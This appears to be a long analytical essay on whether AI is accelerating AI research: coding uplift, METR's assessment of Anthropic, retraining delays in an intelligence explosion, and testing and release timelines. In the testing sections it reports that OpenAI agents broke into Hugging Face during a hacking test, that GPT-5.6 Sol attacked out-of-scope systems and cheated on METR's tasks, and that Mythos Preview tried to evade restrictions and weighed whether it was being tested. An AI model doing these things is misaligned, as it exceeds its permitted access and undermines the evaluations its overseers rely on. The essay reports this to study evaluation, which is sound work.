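Poor substitution between coding and other work cuts the estimated uplift from 2.8 to about 2 if we know only that coding goes eight times as fast, but it hardly changes the estimate if we know that total code rose eightfold. When other work is the bottleneck, faster coders spend the time they save on that work, so their total code doesn't rise much. It can still rise eightfold only if coding becomes so fast that it takes almost no time, which leaves researchers nearly twice as many hours for everything else.

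Kwa also works backward from the table to estimate σ. He thinks Anthropic's staff write less than 23 times as much code per hour as before and spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. If he is right, work other than coding slows researchers down without strictly capping their output.

All of this assumes that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, and Kwa considers three possible reasons. First, AI may write longer programs for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If 1.83 is the right correction, Anthropic's code rose 4.4-fold. After a further correction for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate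 falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Second, people build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that maps all the tasks in a project. Third, they may write more code than is useful because they enjoy it.

Kwa still thinks coding agents alone probably give an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic formula would give an uplift of 3.2.

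A laboratory needs chips as well as researchers, so AI tools speed up its progress by less than they speed up its researchers. Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI research may be roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If so, with the same compute, a laboratory whose researchers work 2.83 times as fast would progress 1.77 times as fast. To double its pace, its researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

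### From written code to released software

Economists have better data on ordinary software development, where they can follow code from the first draft to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of when those developers used AI tools. Their matched event study compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who didn't, and followed how their work changed afterwards.

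Demirer and colleagues measured activity in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports an even larger gap for one generation of the tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 65% more output at a later stage.

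That rise in lines, to 8.4 times the old level, is almost the same as Anthropic's. The GitHub developers made 2.8 times as many commits, which led to 1.3 times as many releases. If Kwa's basic formula described these developers, β would be about 0.25, half the value he assumed.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5. Kwa's figure is for coding and other research work rather than AI and human effort, and Anthropic's engineers may get more out of AI than most developers on GitHub. But if the elasticity were 0.25 at Anthropic, an eightfold rise in useful code would mean that its staff wrote about 270 times as much code per hour and spent 1.5% of their time on it. It would be much easier to believe that many of the extra lines add little.

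The study provides stronger evidence about software than about research. A team might publish releases on a fixed schedule and put more into each one, which would hide some of the gain. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. That could reflect people's limited time for apps more than any delay in making them. Matching also can't rule out that developers adopt AI tools just as they get busier, in which case even the estimated coding gains are too high. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between commits and releases, because the gap is so large.

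### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

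METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR included models Anthropic had not released, and dated each from the day most employees could use it. This matters because a new model can help with research for months before its public release.

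The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR team weighed all this with evidence they couldn't publish and settled on about twice the old pace for tasks with clear goals, though METR says 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

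METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, and they have shortened their forecasts largely because of it.

Some of what the staff said fits the idea that AI removes the delays in small experiments first. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea once took a day or more, so some experiments never happened, and that the staff now test many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial,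 developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. In April 2026 it said that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of two. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

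Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is the finding most relevant to time limits, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) Outsiders therefore don't know which waits METR considered as possible limits on the acceleration, or how long they were.

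### Did more chips for experiments cause the doubling?

METR confidently rules out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic was increasing its training compute faster than before. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab also uses chips to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once he accounts for the chips used in experiments, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

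Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa, with labor raised to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs double, progress goes twice as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a log scale. If only labor doubles, progress goes about 1.5 times as fast.

His argument rests on what a company in Anthropic's position would want to do, but such a company may not have been able to get more chips for experiments, or may have needed them to serve customers. If Anthropic did add many chips for experiments, though, the doubling is weaker evidence against limits on research, because the company got around those limits partly by using more chips.

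### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to a faster schedule of releases.

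Both statements can be true. Because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI could be supplying most of the extra effort. A company can also release models more often without making faster progress, if each release is a smaller improvement. And AI may have sped up work at Google DeepMind in the autumn, with an effect that will show only when the next large model finishes training.

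The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic may have better models or use them better. The difference may instead come from the measurements, since the two companies may not track progress in the same way, and METR's figure for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of Google DeepMind.

### A doubling and a limit at ten

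*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if METR is right and AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Those claims, some of which economists have endorsed, hold that extra labor is almost useless without a matching increase in compute. Davidson reasons that only labor has accelerated, and progress sped up anyway. Tadepalli disputes this step. Even so, Davidson changed his mind only slightly on whether compute would hold back fully automated research, because he had always thought the limit was more likely to appear later.

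A doubling in the pace of research shows only that waiting took less than half of the original time, so it reveals little about a later limit. By Amdahl's law, if waiting took 10% of that time, progress could never go more than ten times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to do the rest of their work 2.25 times as fast, compared with 2 times if there were no waiting. Nobody could detect that difference with METR's data.

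*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the uplift to the laboratory's researchers by working backwards from the doubling of its pace. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of past growth and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

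She then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. The pace of algorithmic progress is then the square root of the labor uplift, so the uplift must be between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²). Harder ideas raise it, perhaps to about 10. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported in the polls. This agreement is only weak evidence, because her calculation assumes a particular relation between labor and progress, and the polls are unreliable.

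At the low end of Cotra's range, researchers work 4 times as fast and algorithms improve 2 times as fast. Her square-root rule gives this result, but so does Amdahl's law if a third of the original research time was spent waiting for things AI can't speed up. The two rules' predictions diverge as AI improves.

| Researchers' speed-up | Pace of algorithmic progress, square-root rule | Pace of algorithmic progress, one third waiting |
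|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 3 times |

In the last column, Anthropic's algorithmic progress would already be at two thirds of its maximum speed, so AI that did all the company's research instantly would speed it up by only another 50%. Under the square-root rule, algorithms could eventually improve ten times as fast. But if algorithms had supplied half of total progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, total progress would be only 5.5 times as fast.

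The true relation may also change over time. Researchers could replace long experiments with many short ones, which would raise the ceiling. But Davidson thinks much of future progress could depend on algorithms that work only in very large models, in which case each further step would have to wait for a larger training run. He takes METR's failure to find bottlenecks as some evidence against this.

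METR could test which column is more accurate by repeating its assessment with a better measure of uplift than a Slack poll. The next time researchers' uplift grows fourfold, algorithmic progress should double again under the square-root rule but rise by about a third under the version with waiting.

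## Does retraining stop AI from speeding up its own improvement?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better algorithms, developers would use them to build better AI systems, and those systems would find the next improvements sooner. The objection is that this loop can't run faster than developers can train models, because many improvements have no effect until developers train a model with them. If a training run takes three months, a better training method discovered today can't help the AI systems doing the research for at least three months, however many of them there are and however fast they think.

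Most published analyses conclude that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it. The length of the delay depends on how short developers can make their training runs.

### Why five doublings become six

Tom Davidson examines the objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. He first ignores training and estimates how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. If AI does all AI research, his median estimate is about five doublings, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

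He then treats each generation of AI as two consecutive steps, improving the software and training a model with it. To get through a generation in half the time, a developer has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software make the AI good enough to halve the first step. To halve the second, the developer uses one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software.

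A geometric series shows what this does to the calendar. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) as long as the one before. When the first takes time T, an endless series of them takes

T / (1 − 2^(−1/N))

Software can't double forever, but the sum is a convenient measure of how quickly the loop accelerates. It is 7.7T for N = 5 and 9.2T for N = 6, so retraining makes the acceleration take about 20% longer. In Davidson's most aggressive scenario, software has to double only once before the pace doubles. With retraining it has to double twice, which increases the sum from 2T to 3.4T, or 71%.

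Estimates based on past data fall between these cases. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress would grow tenfold in about 17 months after full automation if only the difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it. Their figures imply that software must double 2.6 times before the pace doubles. Adding Davidson's extra doubling raises that to 3.6 and lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

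Davidson and Houlden add the same correction to a simulation that they run many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The chance that an explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without. The chance that it compresses ten years into one is 19% with retraining and 17% without. These small differences are probably noise, since retraining surely doesn't make explosions more likely. The effect is also tiny because the correction works in both directions. When progress slows, developers can let runs get longer again, which softens the slowdown, and every explosion in this model eventually slows as software nears a ceiling. The simulation estimates how much progress is lost by shortening runs, assuming developers can always shorten them.

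### Five months become sixteen

Davidson's note also contains a spreadsheet model, in which the delay is much larger. The scenario begins when a developer finishes training an AI system that can do all AI research. The training run used 10^29 FLOP and took 100 days, and the developer keeps the same chips afterwards. In one version, all the chips search for better algorithms, and each discovery immediately improves the AI researchers. In the other, half the chips search for algorithms and half continue to train the AI system, whose productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training computation.

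At first the extra training makes little difference. Over 60 days, half the chips perform 0.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Better algorithms raise the value of each new FLOP from one effective FLOP to four during that time, so the total reaches only 1.6 × 10^29 effective FLOP. The total is 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200, when the original run is a small part of it.

The table gives the months until software goes to infinity. Davidson uses that point as the end of the explosion, although he expects some other limit to stop it sooner. Software initially doubles about once a month in most of these cases and about twice a month in the last.

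| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if it starts with 100-day training runs, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it starts with 30-day runs. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins. He leaves open the possibility that improvements requiring no retraining could make it much faster.

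Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet never retrains a model from scratch. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes the spreadsheet's training as continuous and cumulative. That is generous because it assumes an old model can absorb every new algorithm. OpenAI's experience with its Dota 2 player suggests that continuing with an old model can take far more training than starting from scratch with the final design.

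### Why the two estimates differ

The theoretical analysis assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run has shrunk to ten days by the time software improves ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet instead assumes that software suddenly starts to improve ten times as fast when the latest run still took 100 days.

A delay of fixed length hurts more when everything else is fast. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests modeling it with an equation in which the rate of improvement today depends on how good the AI was T months ago. In the simplest case, where improvement is proportional to capability, the growth rate g satisfies

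g × e^(gT) = k

Here k is the growth rate with no delay. The table solves this for training delays of one and three months.

| Software doubling time with no delay | With a one-month delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10.7 months | 11.9 months |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |

The first row is roughly the pace that Davidson took as normal in 2025. At that pace, a three-month training run slows software progress by 19%. At the starting pace in his spreadsheet, the same run makes software progress 2.4 times slower.

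Apart from any waiting, research in the spreadsheet also slows because half the chips go to training, so the search for algorithms starts at half speed. That alone could double the length of the explosion, and a doubling is the whole slowdown in two of the three cases with a 30-day first run.

If software efficiency doubles every month, its continuous growth rate is 8.3 a year, and the formula for the longest useful run gives a limit of about six weeks. A developer who saw the speed-up coming would therefore not start a 100-day run, since by the end its algorithms would be a tenth as efficient as the newest ones. The 30-day column seems the better guess if automation arrives gradually, and the 100-day column if it arrives as a surprise.

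### What has changed since 2025

Davidson wrote in March 2025 that a leading training run took about three months and that one to two years passed between frontier models.

The first figure still holds, and Chan and colleagues say that runs can now take three months or more. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Under Davidson's rule, that should have halved the length of Anthropic's runs, but runs have not become shorter. This is weak evidence against the rule, because Anthropic's recent run lengths are not public. Developers have visibly preferred to make models bigger, though. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report. The run was OpenAI's largest so far, and its first for a flagship model in which earlier models did much of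 the supervision.

The second figure is out of date. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 by July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed two months later. Not all of these were newly pretrained, but gw infers that only five to six months separated OpenAI's two big base models of 2026.

This correction makes the objection stronger. If a developer improves the software and then trains for three months, the run takes up a quarter of a one-year cycle or an eighth of a two-year cycle. Speeding up everything else could therefore make the whole cycle at most four to eight times faster. In a six-month cycle, the run takes half the time, so the limit is a factor of two unless runs get shorter.

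In practice the steps overlap, as Davidson acknowledges, because researchers continue to improve the software while a model trains. A company could also stagger its runs. With three clusters, it could start a three-month run and finish another every month. However, each model would have a third of the chips, and a new training method would still take three months to produce a finished model. Release dates are therefore a poor measure of the feedback loop's speed. The relevant measure is the time it takes to go around the loop once, which Ord calls the generation time.

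### Can the runs shrink?

Davidson's result depends most on his parenthetical assumption that developers can spread training over enough chips. If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow the explosion much more. When better algorithms halve the computation in a training run, the same chips finish in half the time only if they can divide the smaller job as efficiently as the larger one.

The assumption looks safe for pretraining even if runs become much shorter, since latency sets a minimum of only hours for a model of today's size. It is more doubtful for reinforcement learning on long tasks. A run of 1,000 updates on four-hour attempts takes three weeks even if training tolerates a lag of eight updates. Finishing in the ten days that Davidson's rule calls for would require fewer updates, quicker attempts or a longer lag.

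Much depends on what the model is learning. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in only four hours by playing against itself. A computer can play a game of chess in moments, and the rules settle who won. An AI system learning to run research projects can't be scored as quickly or with as much certainty.

### Improving a model that already exists

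Some improvements take effect without a new pretraining run. Developers can write better prompts or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and split up a task. They can fine-tune the model, training it briefly on particular skills, or continue its training. They can also make it cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson cite several of these methods in answer to the objection, and they expect developers to search hard for more if training becomes the bottleneck.

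OpenAI's recent models are the best public evidence of how far such methods go. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on base models from the era of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If so, most of the gains over more than a year came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer on each answer. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but it credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the reasoning ability of o1 and o3. It did pretrain a new model in that period, GPT-4.5, but that model never became its main product.

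Davidson draws a similar conclusion about the whole field in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He writes that a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace steady. He and Houlden had earlier given these methods a smaller share. They started from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months and shortened it to six to allow for improvements made after pretraining. That would make such improvements about 30% of software progress, but it was a guess.

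Companies had other reasons to hold back on pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. In the article, an Epoch AI researcher estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

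The pause then ended. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". The company's models began improving much faster at predicting text in early 2026. OpenAI seems to have relied on work on an existing base model for more than a year, but it returned to large pretraining runs once it could.

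Reinforcement learning avoids pretraining but still takes calendar time, and more of it as tasks lengthen. Only better prompts, scaffolding and more efficient inference come close to the instant improvements in the version of Davidson's model that leaves out retraining, and each has its own limits.

Ord expects a system that only redesigns its own scaffolding to improve quickly and then stop, because the underlying model stays the same. Lower running costs let a company run more AI researchers at once, but each one adds less as their number grows. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the pace of software progress grows with the number of parallel AI workers to the power 0.3, so running ten times as many copies only doubles it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that efficiency gains alone eventually leave the tasks that AI still can't do as the bottleneck.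 For example, if a model can't judge which experiments are worth running, running a hundred copies of it doesn't remove that bottleneck.

AI systems may also need retraining to understand their own discoveries. In his 2026 article, Davidson argues that today's models know the transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and code files that people wrote about it. A design that an AI system invented last week has no such literature. Developers would have to generate many varied examples of the new technique and train on them, or the AI systems doing research would be worse at using the new methods than the old ones. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow the early part of an explosion. He thinks it no longer stops progress from accelerating once learning methods improve enough to offset it.

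### Can the loop shrink to nothing?

Eth and Davidson accept that none of these ways round may work well enough, and they argue that an explosion could happen anyway. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A developer can use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the other factor of 10 to train a better model. If every run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, an endless series of runs takes only

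first run / (1 − k)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, total training time approaches 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs don't make the AI researchers any better, so progress has to keep accelerating on the remaining gains. Eth and Davidson concede that this might not be possible.

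Ord's paper is the most direct criticism of this picture. He shows that when improvement comes in separate rounds, a capability can go to infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on don't shorten fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. The rounds in Eth and Davidson's series do, as long as the series continues. Ord expects the shortening to stop at some minimum training time, and he notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim it could continue forever.

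The practical effect depends on the minimum run time. In the example with a first run of two months and k = 0.75, the developer reaches a one-week minimum after about seven months and can then train 52 generations a year. With a six-week minimum, the developer reaches it by the third run and never trains more than nine generations a year, up from six at the start.

A floor on the time per generation also doesn't stop acceleration by itself. If every generation takes three months but each improves on the last by a larger factor, first 2, then 4, then 16, progress is still faster than exponential. Ord's argument rules out infinite progress in a finite time, so the months in Davidson's table are best used to compare cases. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by a fixed proportion. Progress would then accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a steady,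 very high rate once they stopped getting shorter, and level off as software reached its limits. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research could slow progress earlier, even if training were instantaneous.

There is very little data on how low the floor lies. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Eth and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, write that they lack direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes such as training runs could slow progress. They think that repeatedly improving one model and training more efficiently could both help, but they can't say how much. They want governments to consider making companies report how much training runs and experiments slow them down. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

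## How long do testing, release and learning from use take?

For the leading models of 2026, testing and release took weeks, and a company or a government could have shortened most of that time by deciding differently. Learning from use can take much longer. For example, a developer that wants a model to run a business well has to wait to see how the business does.

### From first internal use to release

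Developers start testing a model before training ends, using saved snapshots. The clearest starting point for measuring the time to release is the day a company's own staff begin to use the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, that day was February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic released the model to selected partners six weeks later, on April 7.

Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours before giving most staff access. A team ran about a dozen tests in parallel, including automated audits, a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff, and attempts by security specialists to make the model steal its own parameters. Over the next six weeks, staff reported problems and the company adjusted the training several times in response. Experts tested whether the model could help people make biological weapons, and outside organizations, including government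 bodies, ran their own tests.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, fifteen weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a slightly stronger model with safeguards against such uses.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had more interruptions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks to secure its research computers, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

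After testing Astra, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards good enough for release. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access on September 3 and that paying users would follow within days.

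Four weeks passed between the warning and the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

Outside evaluators often get less time than a company's own testers. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before release.

These periods are short by earlier standards. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later.

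### Have releases come closer together?

The table shows when OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their main models, with the time since the previous model in the same column.

| OpenAI | Gap | Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | – | Claude 2, July 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 14 months | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 8 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.5 months |
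| o3, April 2025 | 7 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 11 months | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 months | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2 months |
| | | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 months |

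Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from about six and a half months (Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to about two (Opus 4.5 to Fable 5). OpenAI's 11-month gap before GPT-5.6 is misleading, because the company released at least four smaller updates during that time. If smaller updates count throughout, OpenAI's average gap fell from about four months before GPT-5 to about two after it.

Releases have therefore sped up by a factor of two or three, depending on what counts as a new flagship. Some recent releases are small steps. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's system card, mentions very similar system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic published all four system cards within nine weeks.

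### How overlap hides the length of a cycle

A company can stagger whole development cycles in the same way as training runs. If training and testing a model takes six months and the company starts a new one every two months, it soon has three in progress and releases one every two months.

OpenAI's work on successive models overlapped in 2026. It warned about Astra's hacking ability four weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, so it must have started developing Astra well before then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28, six days before Astra's release.

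Slow tests can overlap with training too. Anthropic's trials with human participants take longer than automated tests, so it ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It then used the automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model. Testing a snapshot saves time but could miss a dangerous ability that appeared late in training.

Overlap doesn't shorten the wait for a model that can use all the lessons from an earlier model's public use. In the example with a six-month cycle, the first model comes out at the end of month 6. A model started that day can use everything people learned from the first one, but it comes out in month 12. The two models released in between were already partly built. Developers can still change the later stages of a model's development, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind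 the Hugging Face break-in into a new test of whether models attack systems outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, attacked such systems in about half of the trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

### Which tests can more chips speed up?

More chips speed up tests that consist of many separate attempts. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). One A100 would take about 80 years to do this, but 10,000 could do it in about three days.

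Extra chips speed up testing much less when a single test takes a long time. As with long attempts in reinforcement learning, running a thousand copies of an agent on a week-long task produces a thousand results, but none until the end of the week.

Somebody also has to check the results. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. More chips would have produced more attempts, but METR would still have had to decide how to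 score them.

Rare failures are a different problem. If a failure happens with probability p each time a model is used, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in a fraction p of responses, a tester needs about 3 / p responses. Anthropic's monitoring found early versions of Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of their responses, and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in fewer than 0.0002%. At exactly those rates, a tester would need about 30,000 responses for the first behavior and 1.5 million for the second.

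How long it takes to learn from use depends on how many people use the model. If 200 testers each get 500 responses a day, collecting 1.5 million responses takes 15 days. With 100,000 users at the same rate, it takes 43 minutes. Limiting access makes a failure less harmful but also delays its discovery, a conflict Anthropic notes in its account of the 24-hour review.

Simulated use can replace real use only if the simulation is realistic. The most serious problems with Mythos Preview appeared in long sessions on computers connected to a network, which are hard to imitate in Anthropic's automated audits. The 24-hour review missed these problems, which Anthropic found only by monitoring real use inside the company. Models can also detect that they are being tested. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered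 whether it was in a test.

Replaying real tasks brings testing closer to real use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A replay can run on many chips at once, but a test of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 500,000 tasks.

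### Does skill come only from contact with the world?

Developers also learn from use which skills a model lacks, and some writers argue that this feedback will set the pace of progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The argument has four steps:

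1. AI systems become good at the tasks they can practice.
2. For most kinds of work, companies have text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Training on that text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. Companies can't simulate the missing practice, because they don't know what success looks like.
4. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

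Reed expects that AI systems in a data center without this contact will raise their test scores but not get much better at real work. His example is SWE-bench, a test of programming skill. Automatic graders accepted many solutions to its problems, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of them.

Reed argues that better learning algorithms would not make up for missing examples, because a model that learns a hundred times more from each example still learns nothing if there are none. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet, since nobody knows whether customers will like a new product until they can buy it. He calls this part of the argument more speculative.

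Coding is his main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself and AI companies can learn from using their own coding tools. His argument is therefore weaker against a software intelligence explosion than against the claim that such an explosion would quickly spread to everything else. It isn't a reason to expect AI research itself to slow down, except where researchers rely on tests that measure the wrong thing.

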